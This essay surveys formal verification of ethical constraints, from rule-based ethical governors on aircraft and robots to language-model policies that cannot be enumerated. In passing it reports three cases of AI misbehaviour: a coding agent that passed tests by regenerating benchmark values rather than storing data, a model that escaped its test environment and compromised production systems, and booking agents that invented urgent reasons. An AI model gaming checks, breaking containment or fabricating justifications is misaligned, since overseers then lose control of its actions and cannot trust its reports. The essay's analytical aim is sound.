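# Limits of formally verifying ethical constraints when policies are learned rather than enumerated

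## Policies, ethical constraints and what a proof about them says

Formal verification is mathematical proof that every behaviour of a modelled system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels and cloud services, and some researchers have applied it to machines that choose their actions by ethical rules. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail on a runway. A planner offers three escape routes, each labelled with the harms it risks. The control program turns the aircraft left because damage to the aircraft and some runway lights ranks as less serious than hitting a person or another plane. Programs of this kind are small enough for a computer to check every choice they could face.

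The possible actions of a language model that handles customers' complaints are harder to list. The model may compose a letter or a sequence of tool calls, which are commands that search a database, send an email or issue a refund. It does not choose from a list of possible letters, and nobody has marked in advance which letters would mislead the customer. An ethical constraint is a requirement on conduct, such as a prohibition, a duty or a ranking of wrongs. It can apply to the letter as well as to the aircraft, but proving that the language model respects it is harder.

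### Policies

In control theory and machine learning, a policy is whatever maps an agent's situation to its next action. It can be a program, a table or a neural network. The situation may include the past: Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define a policy as a function from the whole history of states and actions to an action, with "memoryless" policies, which depend only on the current state, as a special case. Other definitions allow for chance, so that the policy gives each action a probability. (Dennis and colleagues use the phrase "ethical policy" for something else, the ranking of harms that their program consults.)

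The aircraft has an enumerated policy, which uses explicit rules to choose from a finite, written-out list of actions. A learned policy gets its behaviour from training, usually through the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what it computes. Some learned policies still pick from a short list. For example, a network that steers a car might have only three outputs, for left, straight and right. A generative policy is a learned policy that composes its action, whether a text, a program or a movement.

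A neural network is in effect a very long arithmetical formula that takes in a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer of a typical network multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) analyses classifier networks, in which the last layer gives one number per option and the network chooses the option with the largest number. A robot may use the final numbers directly, as speeds or joint forces. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on examples or on a reward signal. Nobody writes a rule such as "if a person is on the right, do not turn right", and the weights need not contain such a rule in a form that a reader could recognise. Learned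 robot policies also tend to do badly in conditions unlike those of their training, and small deliberate changes to their input can make them fail (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

A language model repeats this kind of calculation for each token in its reply. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network scores every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random and adds it to the text, so the same prompt can yield different replies. Settings outside the network also affect the draw. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, and top-k restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) rightly includes these settings in its definition of the agent's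 policy, because changing the temperature changes the policy even if the weights stay the same.

What counts as one action is partly a matter of convention. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Frans, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which trains coding agents, treats a whole generated sequence, such as one tool call, as a single action. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), the set of actions contains every possible sequence of tokens, together with every call to a fixed set of tools with the arguments filled in. The list of tools is short, but the list of possible arguments need not be. For example, an agent may have a single tool for sending email, and almost everything of ethical interest is then in the content of the message.

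### Specification, model and proof

A proof about a policy requires a specification, which formally states what the policy must satisfy, and a model of the setting in which the policy acts. The classical model is a transition system, which consists of states, actions, the moves between states that each action allows, one or more starting states, and labels showing which simple facts hold in each state. A behaviour is any sequence of states, possibly infinite, that these moves allow.

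Manganaris and colleagues use the example of a robot in a building with two offices, a conference room, a storage room and a break room. Specifications for such a robot use temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences in time. The two most important operators here are "always" and "eventually". "Always" expresses a requirement that must hold at every moment, such as the robot staying out of the conference room whenever it is in use. "Eventually" expresses a requirement that must come true at some moment, such as the robot visiting the break room. A single intrusion on a meeting shows that the robot has broken the "always" requirement, but waiting can never show that it has broken the "eventually" one, because it may still visit the break room later. The operators can also be combined, so "always eventually in the first office" means that at every moment, another visit to that office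 is still to come.

"The model satisfies the formula", written M ⊨ φ, is a claim about every behaviour the model allows. If one behaviour in a billion breaks the formula, the claim is false. Testing supports a weaker claim because it samples executions, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts it. A thousand runs in which a robot stayed out of the conference room do not show that it will stay out on the next run, when somebody may have propped open a door that was shut throughout the tests.

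Model checking is a form of verification in which software follows every possible move from every state that the modeled system can reach. It then either confirms the formula or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish this from falsification, which also searches for a counterexample but guarantees nothing if it finds none.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, where a computer checks each step of an argument, one proof can cover infinitely many cases, much as a few lines of algebra establish an identity for all numbers. A property can therefore be proved without a finite list of cases, but only if all the cases share some known structure from which the property follows.

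Where outcomes depend on chance, the usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. Volk and colleagues build one for First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. A die determines most turns, and the players have a real choice only when it shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit. The state consists of the fruit left on the trees, the raven's distance and the last throw. A version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states; the full game has about 22,500. Fixing a policy, such as "take from the fullest tree", leaves a random process with no choices, and software can then compute the probability of winning. The software can also check properties of all policies together, such as whether every one of them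 keeps the probability of losing below some bound. Such a bound would also hold for a trained network, whatever its weights, provided that the model includes every action the network can take and has the probabilities right.

### Where a correct proof can mislead

A proof ties a specification to a model, while the people who ask for it care about conduct in the world. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, set out the whole chain for software in a notation they take from requirements engineering. R stands for what the stakeholders require, S for the written specification, W for the assumptions about the environment and P for the program. A correct development satisfies

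P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R.

The program P has to satisfy the specification S, and S together with the assumptions W has to guarantee what people wanted. Formal verification can establish P ⊨ S, but not that S and W were the right things to verify against. Sion and April leave that to human approval and to evidence gathered after release.

The model gap is the difference between the modelled environment and the real one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions proofs that a storage program survives crashes, which may assume that the device saves data in a way it does not. The data are then lost even though the proof is valid. The paper also discusses an incident of July 2026 in which an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test, broke out of an environment that the testers had assumed to be isolated and compromised production systems at the AI company Hugging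 Face. No theorem failed in that incident, but isolation is the kind of assumption that a proof about an agent would list.

Some roboticists have responded to the model gap by narrowing what they claim to prove. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue that no model of the real world can be precise, so they verify a robot's decisions relative to its beliefs, meaning the entries in its store of information. They prove, for example, that whenever a search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The theorem still holds if the sensors miss someone under the rubble and the robot leaves. They defend this approach by arguing that we judge people the same way, by whether they chose competently given the information they had. That is a reasonable standard for blame, but it does little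 to protect a survivor the sensors miss. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) attach the same condition to their proof that an agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The specification gap is the difference between what someone wrote down and what they meant. Krentsel and colleagues call it the requirement gap. In their main example, a coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. The written requirements omitted the obvious point that a database must keep what its users put into it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to state it either. Formal verification against the same requirements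 would also have accepted the program if it had modelled the workload with the same predictable values.

A further problem with ethical constraints is that people disagree about what to specify. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point to dilemmas that have no agreed solution, and doubt that collecting stakeholders' values is enough to guarantee a correct system. Even an agreed text may be hard to turn into a formal specification. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reviewed published standards for robots, medical equipment and vehicles, and concluded that such documents could not yet be turned into specifications that a tool could check. *Intent Formalization* (2026) still describes the absence of formal specifications as a key bottleneck for ordinary code, where the intentions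 are usually less contested than in ethics.

A proof can also concern a component other than the one that acts, which creates a component gap. Szász and colleagues found this gap in neural network verifiers, which proved facts about a network that computes with exact real numbers, although the network in use computes with rounded ones and can behave differently. The gap can be larger in a robot. Fisher, Dennis and Webster reserve formal proof for the program that makes the high-level decisions, and rely on mathematical analysis and testing for the control systems and hardware that carry them out. Similarly, when engineers put a rule-based supervisor around a language model, a theorem about the supervisor covers only the model conduct that passes through it.

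Krentsel and colleagues hold that nobody can, in general, certify that the specification gap or the model gap is closed in an open and changing world. They support this with an argument rather than a measurement, but the argument is hard to rebut because evidence that a model has left something out must come from outside the model. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. If the only requirement for an 8-bit adder is that it output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, both gaps can close, because the requirement fits on one line and there are only 65,536 pairs. The gaps reopen if the circuit's timing or power consumption also matters. A requirement such as "Do not deceive the customer" is far less bounded than the adder's.

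Enumerated policies have these gaps too. The aircraft's planner may label a route wrongly, and a reader may dispute the ranking of harms. But engineers have a tractable way to prove P ⊨ S for the aircraft, because its options come in a short, labelled list. They have no such way for the language model. Without the list and the labels, they can try to prove something about the network directly, or about a monitor, shield or wrapper that stands between the network and the world. The question is then which ethical constraints engineers can still prove that an agent with a learned policy will respect, which component the proof covers, and what assumptions the proof needs.

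## How a rule-based ethical governor is verified

### From vetoing plans to ranking them

An ethical governor is a component that checks an agent's options against ethical rules before the agent acts. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's robotics group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which designed it for autonomous weapons. Whenever the weapon's planning software proposes lethal force, Arkin's governor intercepts the command. It collects the relevant facts in logical form and tests them against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes the attack if a prohibition applies or an obligation is unmet. Otherwise it searches for the weapon and release point that are likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. In one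 simulation, the governor stopped an unmanned aircraft from firing on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as cultural property.

A veto works well when doing nothing is acceptable, but the aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway has to act. Each of its three escape routes risks some harm, and a governor that blocked all three would leave it rolling towards the plane ahead. In 2013 Dennis and colleagues therefore moved the governor inside the agent and had it rank the available plans and select the least unethical one. The agent may then violate an ethical concern, but only when no more ethical plan is available.

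### How Ethan compares plans

They built this into a programming language called Ethan. An Ethan program consists of beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan states when it applies and what to do. For example, if the agent's goal is to complete the mission, and it believes that all is well and that it has a route, it follows the route.

The programmer starts with general concerns, which are, from most to least serious, to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property. These are too abstract to apply directly, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. The programmer therefore lists the concrete outcomes that would violate a concern in each phase of flight, such as lining up for take-off or cruising, and ranks each outcome, with higher numbers for worse violations.

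In normal operation the agent uses plans from its own library. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air, the aviation code that pilots follow. The agent uses ethical reasoning only when the library has no plan for the situation, or when the applicable plans have failed. It then sends its goal and the list of current concerns to an outside planner. It does not send their ranks, because its designers preferred not to reveal its priorities. The planner returns new plans with violation labels, which list the concerns each plan might violate and which all later steps depend on.

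To choose among the labelled plans, the agent compares them from the gravest concern down. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, who build on this line of work, write a rule of the same kind compactly. Let Vᵢ(p) be the number of concerns of rank i that plan p violates. For two plans p and q, find the highest rank i at which Vᵢ(p) and Vᵢ(q) differ. Then

p is better than q if Vᵢ(p) < Vᵢ(q).

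If the counts agree at every rank, the plans tie.

In the brake-failure case, turning left risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and harm to a member of the airport staff who has strayed onto the field (rank 3). Going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway (rank 4). Only the route straight ahead violates a concern of rank 4, so it is the worst of the three. Of the two turns, only the right one violates a concern of rank 3, so the aircraft turns left. The left turn violates two concerns and the route straight ahead only one, but the number of violations matters only among concerns of equal rank. The rule also ignores how badly a plan violates a concern, so a scratched wing counts the same as a wrecked aircraft.

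In another case, the aircraft runs low on fuel, and less serious concerns break a tie between landing sites. Landing in a field with people in it violates concerns of ranks 5 and 2. Landing in a field with overhead power lines violates ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, and landing on an empty public road violates ranks 4 and 2. The field with people is eliminated first because it is the only option that violates a rank 5 concern. The other two options are equal at rank 4, so the road is chosen because it does not violate a rank 3 concern.

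The 2013 paper's code for the brake-failure case numbers the ranks in reverse, from 4 for the agent's own aircraft down to 1 for the manned one, presumably by mistake. If the agent applied the paper's rule to those numbers, it would drive straight at the manned aircraft. A proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either numbering, because the agent would still be choosing the best plan according to that ranking.

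### Checking every choice

Dennis and colleagues used a model checker called AJPF, which runs the agent program itself, not a separate description of it. At the points where the program takes in facts about the world, the checker supplies one set of facts, lets the program run until it finishes or reaches a state already examined, then backs up and supplies a different set. Dennis explains the method in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* with a robot that can believe two things, that there is an obstacle and that there is a path, which gives four combinations. If the robot tries to stop in both combinations that include an obstacle, then it always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle.

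The case that Dennis and colleagues verified in 2013 involves an erratic intruder. The unmanned aircraft is cruising when another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, so it turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The library has no other plan, and the outside planner offers three:

- turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2);
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4);
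- make an emergency landing, which breaks a rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2) and risks collisions with objects on the ground (rank 3) and with an aircraft (rank 4).

The agent turns left first. In the story the intruder matches this turn as well, and the agent then returns to base. For the proof, the intruder could appear or vanish at any moment, so any of the plans could succeed or fail. The model checker established four properties:

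- If the chosen plan breaks the turn-right rule, every other untried plan violates at least one of the four concerns.
- If it breaks the 500-foot rule, every other untried plan breaks that rule too or risks a collision of either kind.
- If it risks a collision with objects on the ground, every other untried plan risks a collision of either kind.
- If it risks a collision with an aircraft, so does every other untried plan.

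Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states.

These four properties are weaker than the plan order itself. A faulty version of the program that preferred the emergency landing to the return to base would still satisfy all four, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Yet the landing also endangers people and things on the ground. Dennis and colleagues say further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. They call the work preliminary and leave open how well it scales.

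The group varied other things in later work, and Dennis lists three ways to generate the cases for the aircraft. The checker can keep the plans and their labels fixed and vary which plans succeed, as with the intruder. It can vary which plans are available, for instance to confirm that the aircraft lands on a road only if it has no empty field. Or it can leave the plans anonymous and try every combination of violated concerns. With this third method, the result does not depend on how a particular planner labels a manoeuvre, because it covers every set of labels the planner could return, including wrong ones.

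### Labels from a simulation

In the aircraft cases the researchers wrote the labels by hand, whereas a consequence engine computes them. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each available action and records the outcome for the robot and the people around it. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built one for small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while other e-pucks, standing in for humans, headed for the hole. The robot could save them by driving towards them, which triggered their collision avoidance and turned them aside. It succeeded every time with one "human", but with two it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

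Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt this engine in a form that AJPF could check. Their version adds up the severity of each action's predicted outcomes for humans and keeps the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot. A separate routine then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

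Model checking needs a finite set of states, so the model replaces the laboratory floor with a 5 by 5 grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, while each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human it would have to reach. They did prove, for each human, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

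Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities. The first human never falls into the hole, but the second falls in with probability 0.71875. The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until the humans have moved at least once, and its own first move takes it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. From there the hole blocks its way to the second human. The conditional theorem therefore holds even though the second human usually falls, because in those runs the robot has no safe path when it needs one. Dennis and colleagues note that a robot choosing at random among equally good first moves would have performed differently. They attribute the gap between their figures and the laboratory results mainly to the crudeness of the grid.

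They also checked the engine without a grid. A test program gave it four abstract actions and assigned each a combination of four possible outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. Each action has 16 possible combinations, which makes 65,536 cases, and the checker covered them all. In every case, the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all the other actions are predicted to do the same. It selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if each of the others is predicted to put the robot or a human in the hole or involve a human in a collision. These theorems hold however bad the simulator is, because they concern only how the engine uses the predictions it receives.

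The theorems do not cover some of the engine's limits. It evaluates only the next action, so it cannot avoid a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones available afterwards. It gives every outcome for humans priority over every outcome for the robot, so it cannot let the robot come slightly too close to someone to escape destruction. It also assigns an outcome the same severity in all circumstances, which Dennis and colleagues expect to be too simple for a robot in the home, where privacy may conflict with a duty to report something.

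### A governor on a physical robot

The most developed system in this line runs on a NAO, a small humanoid robot. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, wanted a governor that could start actions as well as judge them, so that the robot could step in to prevent an accident. Winfield's first engine managed this by treating every square of a grid as a possible destination. Bremner and colleagues doubt this would work in most settings, because dividing up the space sensibly is difficult and simulating many options takes too long. Their robot starts with the few destinations that its ordinary controller supplies. If all of these leave a human too close to danger, a planning module adds three points at which the robot could intercept the person. The rule that generates these points is specific to the experiment, and Bremner and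 colleagues say it does not generalise well.

Bremner and colleagues use Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from fiction, as their test code of ethics. Under these laws, a robot must protect humans, obey them unless that would harm a human, and protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. They acknowledge the laws' shortcomings and chose them because they are familiar and simple. The 3 by 2.5 metre arena held a dangerous object, a safe object, the robot and a second NAO that played the human. In one trial, the "human" ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object and then walked towards it too. The robot first went to intercept the human, who stopped, and then obeyed the order. The simulated walking times were inaccurate, so the robot met the human from the side instead of on the planned path, but it replanned about once a second, which made up for the error.

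For the proof, Bremner and colleagues isolated the module that makes the ethical decision. The module compares options in pairs, for example by how far each leaves the human from danger. The checker ran the module with every possible result of each comparison (the first option is better, the second is better, or neither is) and tested one property for each law. The property for the first law is that the robot never selects an option if the alternative is safer for the human.

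With two options, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three, Bremner and colleagues stopped the checker after a week. Many of the cases it was exploring could not occur in reality. In one such case, for instance, A is safer than B, B is safer than C and C is safer than A. The module then finds no best option and selects nothing, so the claim that it always selects something failed quickly. Bremner and colleagues then added the assumption that the comparisons never run in a circle. With that assumption the proofs succeeded, but the model had 1,708,076 states and each property took between 64 and 76 hours to prove, more than 5,000 times as long as with two options.

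They argue that three options are enough because the planning module adds exactly three. But in their rescue trials, the robot compared five: the two objects and the three interception points. The gap is probably harmless in practice.

A routine that picks the best item from a list works the same way for five items as for three, and a general proof in a proof assistant could probably cover lists of any length. Still, the model checker did not examine the case the robot faced.

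The proof also applies to a translation of the decision module. The robot runs Python code, from which a program generates the Java structures that AJPF checks. In the 2015 work, researchers had rewritten the engine by hand. Bremner and colleagues automated the translation to improve on this, but for full assurance they recommend a model checker that works directly on Python.

### What the proofs establish and what they assume

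All these results have the same form. Let L be the list of options in front of the agent. If the agent chooses p, then

p is in L, and no q in L is better than p.

"Better" here means better according to the labels and ranks that the agent holds, so this theorem, like the one about the search-and-rescue robot, is relative to the agent's beliefs. Bremner and colleagues describe such proofs as showing that the agent acts for the right reasons. The theorem is useful because it rules out a whole class of programming errors for every combination of inputs in the model. An investigator who later finds that the robot did harm can therefore look for the cause in the inputs.

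However, whether the agent acts ethically depends mostly on its inputs. The proof does not cover how the list of plans is produced. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues did not implement a general planner, but used stand-ins with hard-coded answers for each scenario. If a planner overlooks a harmless route, the agent takes the least bad of the routes it was given, and the theorem still holds.

They also assumed that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If contexts overlap, the ranking can be incomplete. For example, if one context ranks concern A below concern B and another ranks A below C, an agent in both contexts has no way to compare a plan that violates B with a plan that violates C. For unknown contexts, they suggested as future work that the agent could ask a second agent, representing the place it has entered, which outcomes there would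 violate its general concerns.

The assumption that the labels are correct is harder to satisfy. Dennis and Fisher observed in 2018 that the case studies in this field either used very simple methods to establish the facts or had an oracle supply them. Arkin's group, for example, assumed that the weapon could already identify its targets accurately. Simulation can predict a collision, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can detect a threat to someone's autonomy or a breach of privacy within a family. They suggest a separate reasoner for each kind of concern, with one central arbiter using their outputs. Researchers could then verify the arbiter on its own, but would still have to find out how accurate the reasoners are.

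The same difficulty arises in Drechsler and Plump's program, which is intended for use with language models. In one example, an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let the user decide. The program chooses the honest message because the other violates the properties "autonomy" and "non-manipulation". But it reads these violations from yes-or-no entries that another component fills in. If that component labels manipulation as ordinary advice, the program can apply its rules correctly and still choose the wrong message. Such a program's usefulness for ranking a generative model's outputs therefore depends on who or what fills in the entries.

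People outside the system set the priorities, which the agent cannot question. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) still lists as open questions how to identify the stakeholders, how to reason about sequences of actions, and how an agent can get the information it needs to begin ethical reasoning.

### Which properties to prove

In a rule-based system, the priorities are written down, so the people affected can read and approve them. One might argue that this approval makes the system correct by construction and that the priorities therefore need no proof. Dennis and Fisher raised doubts about this kind of approval in 2024 because of a mistake they had made themselves.

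Programmers set up a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the principle forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. In their scenario, the house is on fire and too dark for people to find their way out, so it has to switch on the lights and call an evacuation. The programmers had given people's safety a value of +10 and lights being on a value of −1, because lights consume electricity. The house did not call an evacuation because the principle ruled out using the lights, which counted as a bad consequence, as the means of escape.

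Each line of this encoding looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have approved it. They missed the problem themselves because they had not fully understood the principle's conditions. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad consequence is no longer part of the causal chain that leads to safety.

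The example leads them to separate two kinds of property. The first concerns the implementation, and whether the program always chooses the least bad option according to its theory. The results on the intruder, the consequence engine and the NAO are nearly all of this kind. The smart home could have passed such a test, since its theory required it to refuse to evacuate. The second kind concerns the rules themselves, which researchers check with scenarios in which they already know the right answer. For the smart home, the property was that it always evacuates in a fire, day or night, whatever else is happening. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, it was that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

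Such scenarios can expose a bad rule, but only if someone already knows the right answer, so they do not help with dilemmas that have no agreed solution. Dennis and Fisher offer their two kinds of property as a first step and ask other researchers to work out more systematically which properties a machine ethics system should have.

They want the same properties to apply to systems that learn ethical behaviour from data, but think that formally verifying such systems may be beyond current methods. The exception is systems that learn an explicit set of rules, which existing techniques can check. For the others, they suggest less formal methods such as testing.

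## What it means for a policy's options not to be enumerable

### What the governor's proof rested on

The proofs about the unmanned aircraft and the robots rested on four conditions:

- The agent had a finite list of options, and the list was complete.
- Every option on the list carried a violation label.
- A ranking could compare any two labelled options.
- The component that ranked the options also decided what the agent would do.

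The theorem holds even if the list of options is incomplete. But people usually want to know whether the best option on the list is also the best the agent could have done, and that inference depends on the list being complete.

A trained policy can still meet all of these conditions. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher described GenEth, a program that learned from medical ethicists' decisions which of two actions to prefer. Its developers later connected it to a simulated NAO robot with six possible actions, such as recharging, reminding a patient to take medication and alerting an overseer. The training produced an explicit rule that compares two actions on eight ethical features and divides the possible differences into 13 regions, each with a specified preferred action. A model checker could work through those regions much as it worked through the aircraft's ranks.

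The language model that answers customers' complaints fails three of the four conditions. Nobody has listed the letters it could write or labelled them, and the network writes them without using any ranking of harms. Only the ranking itself would carry over from the aircraft, because the aircraft's rule could compare any two letters once somebody had labelled them.

A proof about how actions are ranked limits what an agent can do only if the agent has to follow the ranking. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes two ways to use a "normative supervisor", a program that works out by logical proof which actions comply with a set of norms. In the original design, the supervisor removes the non-compliant actions before a learning agent chooses. If no action complies, it leaves only those that violate the norms least. The paper's own design instead uses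 the supervisor during training, to punish the agent for violations. The punishments shape the agent's behaviour, but a proof about the supervisor no longer limits what the agent can do, because the agent can still choose an action that the supervisor would have rejected.

### Three obstacles to a list

Continuous options are the mildest obstacle. Suppose a delivery robot can set off in a straight line at any angle up to 45° to either side, and someone sitting ten metres ahead takes up the space between one and two metres to the right. If the robot sets off at an angle θ to the right, it will be 10 tan θ metres to the right when it has moved ten metres forward. Ignoring the robot's width, it hits the person if θ is between about 5.7° and 11.3°. No list could contain every angle, but calculating these two limits is enough to determine which angles lead to a collision, because tan θ always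 increases with θ over this range.

Robot builders have often turned the range into a list, such as the grid in the first consequence engine. A proof about such a list does not cover the positions between its entries, which an interval would include.

Texts are a different matter, because there are finitely many of them up to a given length but far too many to list. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the set of possible responses as 𝒱ᴴ, meaning every sequence of H tokens from a vocabulary 𝒱. With 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives

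50,000²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴⁰

texts. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

Some constraints on texts are easy to verify. Suppose a filter has to stop every letter that contains 16 digits in a row, which might be a card number. The filter reads the letter one character at a time and only has to remember how many digits in a row it has just seen, a number from 0 to 16. A model checker can check those 17 states and prove that no such letter gets through, whatever its length. The proof works because the constraint depends on a simple pattern in the characters, and nobody knows a comparable pattern that all misleading letters share.

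The third obstacle is that the same text can be a different act in a different context, so listing the possible texts does not list the possible acts. "Your refund is on its way" is honest if the company has sent the money and a lie if it has not. Dennis and colleagues could handle context for the aircraft by writing separate concerns for each phase of flight, because there were only a few phases. But the context for a letter may include the company's records, earlier promises and what the customer already believes.

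Even in a fixed context, one letter can fit several descriptions. A letter that mentions a deadline informs the customer and may also pressure them into dropping the complaint. Philosophers of action disagree about whether this is one act with two descriptions or two acts. Engineers can leave that question open. But a rule against pressure applies to the letter only when it is described as pressuring the customer, so they have to decide which descriptions matter, and a longer list of texts would not help them do that.

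### Short lists and open arguments

Many real systems fall between the aircraft and the letter. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a trained taxi agent that can stop or drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. For each action, the agent has learned two numbers, its expected reward and its expected norm violations. Stopping would earn 100 points for letting a customer in, but a norm forbids stopping on the road when there is a parking spot nearby. The agent first keeps the actions with the best violation score, 30 and 50 km/h, then picks the more rewarding one, 50 km/h.

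This selection rule is as easy to verify as the aircraft's because the list is short and complete, and the ranking determines what the taxi does. But the violation labels are now estimates from training. If the agent had learned the wrong estimate for stopping, it would stop on the road, even though a theorem about the selection rule would still hold.

A system need not learn labels that people have written in advance. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) tests trained agents and language models on text-based games in which the player picks from listed actions. The games come with annotations of which actions are unethical, and the paper includes an "oracle" that uses these annotations to minimise violations. The oracle is in effect a governor with perfect labels. It depends on a closed set of annotated scenes, which a complaints department does not have.

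A tool call combines a choice from a short list of tools with open-ended arguments, such as the body of an email. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, gives each tool a unique name and a schema describing it.

An unlimited range of possible arguments to an agent's calls does not in itself rule out exact methods. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies such methods to an agent that books business trips. The company's manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights on routes under 500 km, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. *MENTOR* expresses the order of the calls in temporal logic. For the arguments, it uses a constraint solver, a program that decides whether any values meet a set of conditions and can find such values without listing all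 the possibilities.

Their software also handles some of the dependence on context. It blocks a booking before the distance check but can allow it afterwards. It also tracks each route separately, so a check of Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. It is harder to establish whether the traveller has an urgent reason. Agents that Anand and colleagues ran without these checks often invented one to book business class. In MENTOR, a second language model turns the task description and the tools' replies into the formal facts that the checks use. The solver's verdict on business class follows exactly from those facts, so it can be wrong if they are wrong.

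### Sampling candidates and ranking them

An obvious repair for the letter is to make a list. An engineer can have the language model write n letters in answer to the same complaint, label each one, and send the best. Huang and colleagues analyse a common version of this, called best-of-N, in which a learned scorer rates the candidates. If S is the set of sampled letters and the program sends p, the theorem becomes

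p is in S, and no q in S is better than p.

This is the governor's theorem with "the options" replaced by "the options the model happened to propose". It holds even if every letter in S is false.

If each sampled letter has probability s of being acceptable, independently of the others, the chance that a list of n letters contains no acceptable one is (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 0.05 and n = 32, this is 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, or about one list in five. With the same s, it takes 90 samples to bring the chance below 1%. If only one letter in a thousand is acceptable, a list of 32 contains no acceptable letter about 97% of the time.

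Independence is a fair assumption for repeated samples from one prompt. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses records of a small model that answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce. But it varied a great deal between problems, and Bay and Yearick prove that such variation makes the simple formula too optimistic when s is only an average. Suppose half of all complaints have an acceptance rate of 10% and the other half 0%. The average is still 5%, but 32 samples contain nothing acceptable about 52% of the time, and more sampling can never bring this below 50%.

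Acceptable options can be rare because models tend to repeat themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported heavy overlap between the answers of different models, even to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute its stronger claims, but they also found considerable repetition. Of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river and only seven compared it to an ocean. At that frequency, 32 samples would contain no ocean metaphor about 74% of the time. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied, so engineers can reduce the repetition.

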